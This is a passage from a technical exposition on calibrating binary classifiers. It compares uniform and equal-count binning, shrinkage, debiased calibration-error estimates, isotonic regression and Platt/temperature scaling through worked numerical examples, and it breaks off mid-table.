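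Cross-validation can rule out bad bin widths but cannot identify the best one exactly. Suppose two grids give predictions that differ by 0.03 on a typical input, and the label variance is 0.2. The difference between their squared errors on one example has a standard deviation of about 2 × 0.03 × √0.2 = 0.027, so the average difference over 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.00027. This is precise enough to distinguish 10 bins from 27 if their errors are close to the bounds in the first table. It is not precise enough to distinguish 20 from 27, but the difference between those hardly matters.

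Another rule uses the order of the bin averages. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, start with two equal-count bins and add one at a time until the averages no longer increase from left to right, then use the previous number of bins. They argue that a model trained by maximum likelihood should have a calibration curve that never falls, so a drop is probably noise.

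The rule was designed for measuring calibration error, but it also gives a sensible scale for corrections. If the curve rises steadily with slope L and the scores are evenly spread, the true averages of neighbouring bins differ by L/B. The noise in that difference is about √(2vB/n), where v is the label variance. The noise exceeds the true difference once B³ passes about L²n/(2v), so this limit on B again grows as the cube root of n.

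This reasoning fails where the curve is flat, because neighbouring bins with equal true frequencies will be in the wrong order half the time, and the search will stop early. Roelofs and colleagues found that the rule chose close to the best number of bins for a miscalibrated model but did poorly for a perfectly calibrated one, where measuring the error took at most four bins. Sun and colleagues call the rule heuristic and computationally inefficient.

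### Averaging over many grids

We can average the predictions of many grids instead of choosing one, giving more weight to grids under which the observed labels are more probable. If every frequency is equally likely in advance, a bin with m examples and k positives contributes a factor of k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)! to the probability of the labels. This probability penalises extra bins because it averages over all the frequencies each bin might have instead of using the best-fitting one.

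Take 100 examples, 50 of them positive, and ask whether to split them into two bins of 50.

| Positives in the two halves | Which the labels favour | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | One bin | 4 to 1 |
| 30 and 20 | Two bins | 1.8 to 1 |
| 35 and 15 | Two bins | about 770 to 1 |

A companion to the 2014 paper by Naeini and colleagues, also with the main title *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), applies this idea to every possible way of cutting the sorted examples into bins. One version keeps the single best binning and the other averages over all of them. Averaging takes time proportional to n² to fit, and the same again for each new prediction. Its successor, Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ), from *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), averages over a limited collection of equal-count binnings and takes time proportional to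 n log n to fit.

The same weights would work for uniform grids with different values of B. Averaging grids whose edges lie in different places produces smaller jumps than any single grid. But the average is still constant between neighboring edges, so it discards differences between the scores that fall there. *Classification-augmented survival estimation (CASE)*, a method for predicting survival after liver transplants, adds a term to BBQ that restores some of the variation within each bin.

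### The cost of choosing on the same labels

Fitting the corrections on the labels that selected B weakens the guarantees for each bin, which assume a grid fixed in advance.

One remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every candidate at once. Suppose the candidates have 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 bins, or 155 in total. Allowing each of the 155 bins a failure probability of α/155 replaces log(2B/α) with log(310/α). For α = 0.1 and a final choice of 20 bins, the margin grows by 16 percent. Selecting B on one part of the calibration set and fitting the corrections on the rest keeps the original formula but leaves fewer examples for each correction. The cube-root rule avoids both drawbacks because it sets B from n alone.

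### Shrinking the corrections

A bin just below the break-even point need not go uncorrected. Adding only a fraction λ of the estimated correction leaves an expected squared error of (1 − λ)²r̄² + λ²v/n_k, where v is the label variance. This is smallest at

**λ = r̄²/(r̄² + v/n_k).**

If the earlier bin, with a residual of 0.05 and a label variance of 0.2, has 80 examples, the full correction and no correction both leave a squared error of 0.0025. The formula gives λ = ½, which cuts the error to 0.00125.

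The true residual is unknown, but we can estimate its typical size from all the bins together. In the five-bin example, the squared corrections average 0.00408, and about 0.00093 of that comes from sampling noise. That leaves about 0.00315 as the typical squared residual.

| Scores | Correction | λ | Shrunk correction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.96 | −0.038 | 0.062 |
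| 0.2 to 0.4 | +0.06 | 0.77 | +0.046 | 0.346 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.06 | 0.66 | −0.039 | 0.461 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.10 | 0.61 | −0.061 | 0.639 |
| 0.8 to 1 | −0.10 | 0.61 | −0.061 | 0.839 |

The well-estimated correction in the lowest bin barely changes, while the corrections in the top two bins shrink by more than a third. For a label variance of 0.2, this shrinkage is equivalent to adding about 63 imaginary examples to each bin, with an average label equal to the grid value. The corrected prediction for a bin with only three examples would then stay close to the grid value even if all three labels were 1.

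Shrinking works better with shifted scores than with rounded ones. As λ goes to zero, a shifted prediction returns to the original score, but a rounded one returns to the grid value and still has the rounding loss. In both cases, the shrunk predictions no longer match the average labels on the calibration set, and the Hoeffding margins around those averages do not apply to the shrunk predictions without adjustment.

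### A line in each bin

With one constant per bin, the error shrinks as n^(−2/3) no matter how smooth the calibration curve is, because a constant cannot match the curve's slope within a bin. Even when the curve is the straight line μ(s) = s and the scores are evenly spread, using B bins adds an error of 1/(12B²). Sun and colleagues use this example to show that their 1/B² rate cannot be improved.

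A shifted prediction rises in step with the score, so shifting leaves only the slope of the residual μ(s) − s uncorrected within each bin. If that slope is at most 0.2, then with 10,000 evenly spread scores the best number of bins is about six and the total error is at most about 0.00024. For rounding and correcting a curve of slope 1 under the same conditions, the best number of bins is 19 and the total error is 0.00071.

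Fitting a straight line to the labels in each bin removes the slope entirely, and only the curvature is left. Suppose the slope of the curve changes by at most M per unit of score. With evenly spread scores, the best line in a bin of width w has a mean squared distance to the curve of at most about M²w⁴/720. Each line has two numbers to estimate instead of one, which doubles the sampling error, so the total is at most about

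B/(2n) + M²/(720B⁴).

The best B is then of order n^(1/5), and the error is of order n^(−4/5). For M = 4 and 10,000 examples, five bins give a bound of 0.00029, less than half the bound for the 19 constants.

Lines fitted separately in each bin can give values below 0 or above 1, and they rarely meet at the bin edges. A line fitted to a few examples can slope the wrong way. Like shifting, separate lines rule out a calibration guarantee that holds for every distribution.

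Naeini and Cooper (2016), in *Binary Classifier Calibration Using an Ensemble of Linear Trend Estimation*, avoid the jumps by fitting a connected line made of straight pieces. Their method, ELiTE, minimises the squared error on the calibration set plus a penalty on the total change in slope. The data determine where the line bends, and a larger penalty leaves fewer bends. The penalty also makes the slopes of neighbouring pieces more alike.

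ELiTE fits 50 such curves with different penalties and averages them, giving more weight to curves that fit well and have few bends. Weights based on the standard Akaike criterion led to bad overfitting, while weights based on a version corrected for small samples worked well. In experiments on real datasets, ELiTE often did significantly better than equal-count binning, BBQ and other common methods, and never significantly worse. Naeini and Cooper also tried curved pieces instead of straight ones, but these overfitted the calibration data.

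## Measuring the calibration error that remains

The procedure gives a predictor that is perfectly calibrated on its own calibration set for any bin width, so measuring the remaining error requires a fresh test set.

A binned predictor is easy to test because it gives at most B different predictions, and each one recurs many times. If we test the five-bin predictor on 1,000 new examples, there will be at least 200 examples per prediction on average.

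| Prediction | Test examples | With label 1 | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 400 | 32 | 0.08 | +0.02 |
| 0.36 | 250 | 80 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| 0.44 | 150 | 75 | 0.50 | +0.06 |
| 0.60 | 120 | 66 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 62 | 0.775 | −0.025 |

Weighted by the number of examples, the gaps average 0.035 in absolute value and 0.00145 when squared. Such figures tend to overstate the error, because the test frequencies are noisy too. Corrections fitted to 1,000 examples leave an expected squared calibration error of about 0.0009. A test set of the same size adds the same amount of noise, so the measured squared error averages about 0.0019, twice the true figure. The measured absolute error averages about 0.031, compared with a true value of 0.022.

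### Subtracting the noise

For squared error, we can estimate the noise and subtract it. Take a bin with prediction v, true frequency q and m test examples whose average label is ȳ. On average, (ȳ − v)² exceeds the true squared gap by the sampling variance q(1 − q)/m. The quantity ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that variance, so

**debiased squared gap = (ȳ − v)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1).**

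In the table, the subtracted terms average 0.00097, which leaves an estimated squared calibration error of 0.00048. Its standard error is about 0.001, so the result is compatible with both perfect calibration and the expected 0.0009. The estimate can be negative when the true error is small, and replacing negative values with zero brings back some of the upward bias.

The average of the residual products (y_i − v)(y_j − v) over all pairs of different examples in the bin exactly equals the debiased squared gap. The two labels in a pair vary independently around q, so the expected product is (q − v)².

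Debiasing matters more as the number of bins grows. For a calibrated predictor with label variance u in every bin, the bias of the plain estimate is about uB/n, where n is now the number of test examples. The standard deviation of the debiased estimate is about u√(2B)/n. With 100 bins, 1,000 test examples and u = 1/6, the bias is 0.017 and the standard deviation is 0.0024. The debiased estimator, which comes from meteorology, therefore needs a number of examples that grows with √B instead of B, as Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*.

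No estimator of the absolute error |q − v| is unbiased for every q. The expected value of anything computed from m labels is a polynomial in q, and |q − v| is not a polynomial because it has a corner at q = v.

### Why the predictions must come from a list

Pairing residuals requires examples that share a prediction. A predictor with continuous scores provides almost none, so no amount of data is enough to measure its calibration error without further assumptions.

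To see why, imagine two populations. In population A, the scores are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51 and each label is a fair coin toss, so the predictor is almost perfectly calibrated. Population B is a fixed list of a trillion examples drawn once from A. Each score in B always comes with the same label, so the true frequency of a positive label at that score is 0 or 1, and the calibration error is nearly ½.

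A sample of 1,000 from B has less than one chance in a million of containing the same example twice. Without a repeat, it is indistinguishable from a sample from A, so any estimate comes out the same on average for both populations. Since their squared calibration errors are about 0 and ¼, the estimate must be off by at least about ⅛ for one of them. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the general result that if the scores can take every value in an interval around c, every estimator has an average error of at least c(1 − c)/2 for some distribution, whatever the sample size.

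The same two populations limit what a correction method can guarantee. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, study marginal calibration, the guarantee for a random input, and require it to hold for every distribution. They ask whether a method that gives different outputs to different scores can have a tolerance ε that shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows, for a fixed failure probability α below ½.

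1. In population B, each output belongs to a single listed example, so its true frequency is that example's label. The guarantee then means that the prediction is within ε of the label with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Samples from A look the same as samples from B, so in A, too, the prediction must be within ε of the label with probability at least 1 − α.
3. The true frequency in A is ½ everywhere, so the guarantee also puts the prediction within ε of ½ with probability at least 1 − α.
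4. Both statements hold at once with probability at least 1 − 2α, which is positive. The label is always ½ away from ½, so 2ε must be at least ½.

The guaranteed error therefore never falls below ¼. Binning avoids the contradiction at step 1 because many listed examples with different labels share each output, and their true frequency stays close to ½.

Gupta and colleagues prove this for one-to-one methods, such as Platt scaling and temperature scaling, which apply a strictly increasing function to the scores. They conjecture that it extends to every parametric method with continuous output. A shrinking guarantee is possible only if the predictor sorts inputs into at most countably many groups (groups that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). With countably many outputs, at least one has positive probability and will eventually recur, whereas if the outputs fill an interval, some distribution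 produces no repeats. Shifted scores are not strictly one-to-one, since neighbouring bins can overlap after the shift, but the argument still works because repeated outputs remain very rare.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and population B is contrived because no realistic calibration curve jumps between 0 and 1 from one score to the next. Limiting the curve's slope rules out such curves and makes guarantees possible for continuous methods too, but the data cannot confirm that the limit holds.

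Gupta and colleagues give a confidence interval for each true frequency when the predictor has a finite list of outputs. Its half-width is √(2V·log(3B/α)/m) + 3·log(3B/α)/m, where V is the observed label variance in the bin. In the lowest of the five bins, with V = 0.056 and α = 0.1, the half-width is 0.075 with 400 examples, no better than Hoeffding's inequality gives. With 4,000 examples it is 0.016, against 0.024 from Hoeffding. They also derive a somewhat wider interval that holds at all sample sizes at once. A tester can therefore keep collecting labels until the interval is narrow enough, which would invalidate the guarantee of an ordinary interval.

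### Noise pushes the estimate up and cancellation pushes it down

Practitioners usually estimate the calibration error of a continuous predictor by sorting the test scores into bins and averaging the distances between the average label and the average score in each bin. The machine learning literature calls both this estimate and the exact error the expected calibration error, or ECE.

This estimate is positive even for a perfect predictor. If the scores are evenly spread and perfectly calibrated, the noise in a bin around score s has standard deviation √(s(1 − s)B/n). The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, and the average of √(s(1 − s)) is π/8, so the measured error averages about 0.31√(B/n).

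| Test bins | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 15 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.070 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

With 15 bins and 1,000 examples, a measured error of 0.04 is no evidence of miscalibration. Chatterjee and Barber compute exactly the average squared error that would be measured for a perfectly calibrated predictor. With B bins and n examples, it is almost B/(6n), or 0.0025 here, and its square root is 0.05.

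Positive and negative residuals can also cancel within a bin, which biases the measured error downward. In an example from Chatterjee and Barber, the scores are evenly spread and the mean residual alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, completing 25 cycles across the range, so the true calibration error is 0.2. With unlimited data, five equal test bins give a measured error of zero because each contains five full cycles. Ten bins give 0.04 because each contains two and a half cycles, and the unmatched half does not cancel. Fifty bins give the full 0.2 because each contains a single half-cycle.

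Cancellation is milder in real models. For an image classifier, Kumar and colleagues measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Noise can push the estimate above the true error and cancellation can push it below, so its expected value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, as Futami and Fujisawa (2024) point out in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*.

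### Testing shifted scores on their own grid

Errors within a bin are especially likely to cancel when scores have been shifted, because the average shifted score matches the average label in every bin of the fitting grid. Testing with the same bins therefore shows only sampling error.

For example, an underconfident predictor might have scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and a calibration curve μ(s) = 1.5s − 0.25. With bins of width 0.2, the shift for scores between 0.2 and 0.4 is −0.1. A score of 0.2 becomes 0.1, but its true frequency is 0.05. A score of 0.4 becomes 0.3, but its true frequency is 0.35. The errors follow the same pattern in the other two bins, so the shifted predictor has a calibration error of 0.025, even though the error measured on the fitting grid is zero.

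Shifting the test grid barely helps, because the gap repeats from bin to bin. Any window of width 0.2 inside the range covers one full cycle, so its average gap is zero. If the test bins are half as wide, the average gap in each has absolute value 0.025, and the test captures all of the absolute calibration error and three quarters of the squared error.

The rounded predictor has no such hidden error, but a calibration test doesn't measure the accuracy lost by rounding. In this example, the rounded predictions have a mean squared distance to the calibration curve of 0.0075, nine times the 0.00083 for the shifted ones. Computing the squared error of both variants on the same test examples would be a better comparison, because it needs no bins and includes both the calibration error and the loss from rounding.

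### How many bins to use for a test

Futami and Fujisawa add up the two biases. If the slope of the calibration curve is at most L, the expected distance between the measured and the true calibration error, for test bins of equal width, is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B·log 2/n).

The first term accounts for cancellation and the second for noise. The best B is again proportional to n^(1/3), and the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3). For L = 1 and 10,000 test examples, the best B is about 49 and the bound is 0.12. That is too large to be a useful margin, since many predictors have a calibration error well below it.

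The bound is loose for two reasons. When scores are calibrated and evenly spread, the noise term is more than three times the average noise. The cancellation term accounts for possible cancellation in every bin, but residuals cancel only in bins where the residual changes sign. If it changes sign once and the scores are evenly spread, cancellation affects at most one bin and the loss is of order 1/B². Balancing this loss against the noise term gives a number of bins of order n^(1/5), which is fewer than the rule gives.

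Detecting an error is easier than measuring its size, and the best number of bins is larger. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* studies forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. If a forecast gives a full probability distribution, we can look up the forecast probability of a value at or below the one that occurred. For calibrated forecasts, these probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so a test can count how many fall in each of B equal bins. The signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a deviation of total size ε is about

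**nε²/√(2B).**

Doubling the number of bins lowers the ratio by only about 30 percent. In the paper's example, the test set has 5,000 points and the deviation is a wave with 50 cycles and a total size of 0.127. With 50 bins, each bin holds a full cycle, so the deviation averages out. Keeping the sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities at 0.1 requires a ratio of about 3.3, which allows up to 303 bins. If the deviation were half as large, the limit would be 18 bins, too few to resolve the wave.

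*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* does not cover yes-or-no labels, but the debiased estimate of squared calibration error behaves much the same way. If ε now denotes the root of the squared calibration error, dividing ε² by the standard deviation given earlier gives nε²/(u√(2B)). With 1,000 evenly spread scores, 15 bins and a typical gap of 0.05, this ratio is about 2.5, which is enough to detect the error fairly reliably.

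Chatterjee and Barber estimate the squared calibration error without bins. They sort the n test examples by score, multiply each residual by the next one in the order, add up the products and divide by n. Each product combines two independent residuals with almost equal scores, so its expected value is close to the squared mean residual at that score. On average, this ranking estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it falls short by at most (T + 1)/n, where T is the total distance the mean residual travels up and down across the range of scores. For the residual with 25 cycles, T is at most 20, so with 10,000 examples the shortfall is at most 0.0021 out of a true value of 0.04.

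They tried the method on four pretrained models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, with samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews. They used a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference. The ranking estimate was substantially closer to the reference than the plain binned estimates were. A fixed ten bins worked for only two of the four models. With n/20 bins, the upward bias persisted because the ratio of bins to reviews stays constant as the sample grows. With √n bins, the estimate gradually approached the reference.

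The comparison was with plain binned estimates, but the ranking method is noisier than a debiased one. Each example has only two neighbours, so the ranking estimate is about as noisy as a debiased estimate with n/2 bins. For a calibrated predictor with 1,000 evenly spread scores, its standard deviation is 0.0058, compared with 0.0010 for the debiased estimate with 15 bins. It could not reliably detect a typical gap of 0.05, which is only 0.0025 when squared. The ranking method is therefore best for large test sets and for curves that may be irregular, while a few debiased bins are more sensitive to smooth errors.

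### Tiny changes and large jumps

The exact calibration error is also a flawed target because a tiny change in the predictions can make it jump. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe a population of two equally common inputs, one that always has label 0 and one that always has label 1. Predicting ½ for both is perfectly calibrated because their errors average out. If we lower the first prediction to 0.499 and raise the second to 0.501, the errors no longer average out, and the calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499. The binned error after this change depends on the grid. It is 0 with an odd number of equal bins, because both predictions fall in the middle bin, and 0.499 with an even number, because a bin edge at ½ separates them.

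*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring calibration error by the *distance from calibration*, the smallest average change to the predictions that makes the predictor perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is 0.001.

Binning gives an upper bound on this distance if we add the average bin width, weighted by each bin's share of the inputs:

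**distance from calibration ≤ binned error + average bin width.**

To prove it, replace every score with the true frequency in its bin, which makes the predictor calibrated. A score is at most one bin width from the average score in its bin, and the average score differs from the true frequency by the bin's gap. Averaging over all inputs gives the bound. (Half the width would be enough, because the average distance of the scores from their mean is at most w/2.)

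The *interval calibration error* is the smallest value of this sum over all ways of dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals. Widening the intervals lets more errors cancel but increases the width term. In the two-input example, an interval around ½ that contains both scores has zero binned error and a width of just over 0.002, so the interval calibration error is about 0.002 instead of 0.499.

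The width penalty depends on the bins used in the test, not those used in the correction. For a binned predictor, we can put a very narrow interval around each output, so the penalty is close to zero however coarse the original grid was. The predictor therefore isn't penalized for lost sharpness. The penalty is a useful safeguard for shifted scores, because testing them on the fitting grid of width 0.2 gives a binned error of zero but a bound of 0.2 on the distance.

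With limited data, the sum of the measured binned error and the bin width cannot become very small, even for a perfectly calibrated predictor. If the scores are calibrated and evenly spread, the sum is about 0.31√(B/n) + 1/B for B bins and n test examples. With the number of bins that minimizes it, the sum is 0.087 for 1,000 test examples, 0.040 for 10,000 and 0.019 for 100,000.

Searching over every possible partition is impractical, so Błasiok and colleagues also give an estimator that uses widths of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. For each width, it averages the binned error over many grids with randomly shifted edges and adds the width. The estimate is the smallest of these totals. The random shifts remove the dependence on whether the number of bins is odd or even. In the two-input example, a randomly shifted grid of width 0.1 separates the two scores with probability 0.02, so the binned error averages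 about 0.01 instead of being either 0 or 0.499. Estimating the smallest total to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples, whatever the distribution. If someone must use the ordinary binned error, Błasiok and colleagues recommend at least shifting the edges at random and adding the average bin width.

The interval calibration error is at most four times the square root of the distance from calibration. No measure based only on predictions and labels can improve on the square root, because the distance also depends on which inputs share a prediction. Gopalan and Hu give an example in which half the predictions are 0.6, half are 0.4, and half the labels in each group are 1. If the inputs within each group are all alike, the nearest calibrated predictor is ½ everywhere and the distance is 0.1. If instead the label is certain for one in six inputs in each group (0 among the 0.6s and 1 among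 the 0.4s), the other inputs already have the right predictions, and changing only the certain ones to ½ makes the predictor calibrated. The distance is then at most 0.017, although the predictions and labels have the same distribution as in the first case.

Access to the inputs resolves the ambiguity in principle, but the distance is hard to compute. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding it exactly is NP-hard. Estimating it to within ε takes at least on the order of √N/ε examples, where N is the number of possible inputs.

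## Comparison with equal-count bins, isotonic regression and fitted curves

Recalibration on a uniform grid fixes the bin edges in advance and estimates a separate average in each bin. Most other recalibration methods change one of these two features. Equal-count bins and isotonic regression choose the edges from the data, and fitted curves replace the separate averages with a formula with only one or two parameters.

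### Equal-count bins

Gupta and Ramdas sort the n calibration examples by score and place an edge at every (n + 1)/B-th score. With 999 examples and five bins, the edges are the 200th, 400th, 600th and 800th scores, and each bin predicts the average of the 199 labels strictly between its edges. Zadrozny and Elkan's original version also counts the label of the example on the edge, which changes an average by at most 0.005 in this example.

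On the 1,000 examples used earlier, five equal-count bins would split the crowded range below 0.2 in two and merge the top two grid bins, which hold 120 and 80 examples. The merged bin has 136 positives, so it predicts 0.68 where the grid predicts 0.60 and 0.80. Its standard error is 0.033, against 0.045 for each of the two grid bins. But merging raises the squared error on the calibration set by 0.0019, nearly half of the reduction from the grid's corrections. The split below 0.2 offsets some of this increase if the true frequency differs between the two halves.

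Equal-count bins are narrow where scores are common and wide where they are rare. Compared with a uniform grid, they barely change the average sampling error, but they reduce the sampling error in the worst bin and separate scores more finely where they are crowded.

### Why the same data can set the edges and the averages

Edges chosen by looking at the labels make the bin averages unreliable, as in the earlier example with four labels. Equal-count edges depend only on the scores, and Gupta and Ramdas use a property of sorted samples to prove that this is enough to make the bin averages reliable. With 2m + 1 examples, for instance, a single edge can be placed at the median score M.

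1. Once we know M, the m scores below it behave like m independent draws from the part of the population that scores below M.
2. Each label depends on its own score and not on the other examples. The m labels are therefore independent draws with the true frequency of label 1 among inputs that score below M.
3. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to their average, just as it does in a fixed bin.

The example at the median is not such a draw because its score equals M by construction, so the algorithm leaves out its label. With several edges, the same argument applies to each bin separately, because the examples in different bins are independent given the edges. The algorithm therefore gives up B − 1 labels to place the edges, instead of a large part of the calibration set.

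Their Theorem 3 gives the resulting guarantee. If the scores have a continuous distribution and n is at least 2B, then with probability at least 1 − α every prediction is within

**ε = √(log(2B/α)/(2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)))**

of its true frequency, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. This is the Hoeffding margin from before, with the same count in every bin. For five bins, 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, it is 0.108 everywhere. On the uniform grid the margins ran from 0.076 in the fullest bin to 0.170 in the emptiest.

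Theorem 4 covers the version that adds a random number of size at most δ to each prediction, and it drops the assumption of continuous scores. For a randomly drawn input, log(2/α) replaces log(2B/α) because the bound does not have to hold for all the bins at once. The expected calibration error is at most √(B/(2n)) + δ, measured either as the absolute error or as the root of the squared error.

To choose B, Gupta and Ramdas fix α = 0.1, plot ε against B, and pick a point on the curve by eye, which they admit is subjective.

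| Examples | Suggested bins | Every prediction within | Cube root of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.08 | 17 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 0.06 | 27 |

The suggestions are lower than the cube-root rule because they protect every bin, while the cube-root rule minimises the average squared error.

### The credit-default experiment

Gupta and Ramdas tested the methods on records of 30,000 credit-card customers, some of whom defaulted. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 records and rescaled its scores on another 5,000 with Platt scaling, a fitted curve described below. In each of 100 runs, they drew a calibration set and a test set of 5,000 from the remaining 15,000. Binning methods with a fixed number of bins used ten.

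The first comparison was between equal-count bins that use all the calibration data for both the edges and the averages, and bins that use half for each. The table shows how many examples each version needs for its prediction on a random input to be within 0.1 of the true frequency with probability 0.9.

| Version | Examples required by theory | Examples needed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data for edges and averages | about 17,500 | 1,000 |
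| Same data for both | about 1,500 | 500 |

With 1,000 examples, the probability of an error of at most 0.05 was about 0.79 without splitting the data and 0.63 with splitting, so splitting wastes information. The older theory's estimate of how much data the split version needs was also far too high.

The second comparison added uniform bins, isotonic regression and scaling-binning (a hybrid of a fitted curve and bins), using calibration sets of 3,000 and 7,000 examples. Uniform bins and isotonic regression did well for a random input but failed when every prediction had to be accurate. Both tend to produce a few crowded bins with small errors and several sparse bins with large ones. Equal-count bins beat the split version throughout. Scaling-binning was nearly the best method at 1,000 examples and competitive at 3,000 for tolerances above 0.05, but equal-count bins overtook it at 7,000.

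Theorem 4's guarantee closely matched the measured performance of equal-count bins. With 7,000 examples, the measured curve fell slightly below the guarantee because noise in the 5,000 test labels exaggerates the errors. The experiment covers only one dataset, and Platt scaling had already removed much of the miscalibration before any method was applied. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how the methods handle uneven counts than to how they repair a badly distorted predictor.

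### Good for every user at once

People who act on predictions can lose different amounts from the same error, so a correction that suits one may not suit another. Gopalan and colleagues prove in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that equal-count recalibration is nearly optimal for all proper scoring rules at once, provided the two possible losses for a given prediction differ by at most 1. This includes squared error but not the logarithmic loss.

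The equal-count predictor is compared with curves that lie above any given level on at most r separate stretches of scores. Rising curves and curves with one hump have r = 1. With on the order of r²/ε⁴ examples, the predictor's expected loss is within ε of the loss of the best such curve, even if the best curve differs between scoring rules.

The proof extends the earlier threshold argument for rising curves. Any of these scoring rules is a mixture of simple ones, each corresponding to a user who acts above some threshold. A competing curve crosses a threshold in at most 2r bins instead of one, and those bins together still hold few inputs.

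### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes that the calibration curve never falls and finds the non-decreasing function closest to the labels. The standard algorithm, *pool adjacent violators*, takes three steps:

1. Sort the examples by score and put each in a group of its own, whose average is its label.
2. Find two neighbouring groups where the left average is at least as high as the right one. Merge them and compute the new average.
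3. Repeat until the averages strictly increase from left to right.

Suppose eight examples, in order of score, have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The first two merge and get a prediction of 0, and the last two merge and get a prediction of 1. In the middle, each 1 merges with the 0 after it to give 0.5, and the two pairs then merge with each other, so all four examples get a prediction of 0.5.

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) presents the method as a more flexible form of histogram binning that chooses the partition from the data.

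Isotonic regression doesn't require choosing a number of bins. It keeps many narrow groups where the true frequency rises steeply and pools a wide range of scores where it is flat. For the overconfident classifier described earlier, whose true frequency jumps from 0.6 to 0.9 at a score of 0.95, it would put an edge close to 0.95 however tightly the scores were packed. A uniform grid would have an edge there only if the chosen bin width happened to place one.

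The same fit minimises every proper loss on the calibration set, among all non-decreasing functions. Gopalan and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose one group averages 0.6 and the next averages 0.4, and some non-decreasing function predicts 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Raising the first prediction to 0.5 moves it closer to its group's average, which never increases a proper loss. A similar move works for any other pair of predictions, so the two groups can be merged without increasing the loss. On new inputs, about 1/ε² examples, up to a logarithm, are enough to bring the loss within ε of that of the best non-decreasing function. This is far fewer than the 1/ε⁴ in the theorem for equal-count bins, but the guarantee no longer covers curves that rise and then fall.

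Isotonic regression uses the labels to choose the bin edges, so the order-statistics argument does not apply and the bin averages are biased, most visibly at the lowest and highest scores. If the true frequency is 0.06 at the lowest scores, about 16 examples with label 0 come before the first label 1 on average. Isotonic regression predicts exactly 0 for all of them, so a new example in that range with label 1 would have infinite logarithmic loss.

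*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) notes that isotonic regression avoids the bias of a wrong formula but is more likely to overfit. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) limits the number of equal-count bins so that each holds at least ten items, and notes that isotonic regression has no such safeguard when data are scarce. One remedy is the Venn-Abers method, which fits isotonic regression twice for each new input, once with the input labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1, and reports both predictions. A wide gap between the two indicates that the input's group is small.

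### Isotonic regression against simple bins for real-valued outcomes

Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel compare isotonic regression with bins fixed in advance for real-valued outcomes. They assume that the predictor already gives the true mean outcome for every input, so recalibration can only make it worse, and that the noise around the mean has the same variance everywhere.

For fixed bins, the bound on the added squared error is roughly the variance of the true means, minus the noise variance times the number of occupied bins divided by n. This bound need not shrink as n grows, and in one example the added error does persist. For isotonic regression, the added error always vanishes as n grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/3) when the true means are bounded and n^(−1/6) when they only have a finite variance.

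The comparison makes bins look worse than they would be in practice, because the bound for fixed bins has to cover every possible partition, including a single bin, which discards all the information in the predictions. A grid that becomes finer as the data grow avoids this problem. For yes-or-no labels and a calibrated predictor, the earlier bound for 27 bins and 10,000 examples was about 0.001. The result does show that isotonic regression achieves a vanishing loss without tuning, while a grid requires a sensible choice of B. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel's simulations and insurance case study use only isotonic regression, so the comparison is theoretical.

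Isotonic regression depends on the predictor ranking inputs correctly. If the true mean falls anywhere as the score rises, isotonic regression flattens that stretch, whereas a fine grid reproduces the drop.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Fitted curves share information across the whole range of scores. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, works on the log-odds of the score, logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)). It predicts

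**σ(a·logit(s) + b),**

where σ is the inverse of the logit function, and chooses a and b to minimise the logarithmic loss on the calibration set. Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues made popular for neural networks in 2017, keeps b = 0 and fits only the temperature T = 1/a. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5.

If the curve has the right shape, fitting its two parameters adds at most about 1/(2n) to the squared error, the same as a grid of two bins. With 10,000 examples this is 0.00005, compared with 0.00068 for 27 bins. The intercept b can also correct exactly for a change in the base rate. If the odds of the event double while positive and negative cases look the same as before, adding log 2 to every log-odds corrects all the predictions.

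A curve of the wrong shape leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The next table shows both curves fitted to the five-bin example, with every score treated as its grid value.

| Scores | Label average | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
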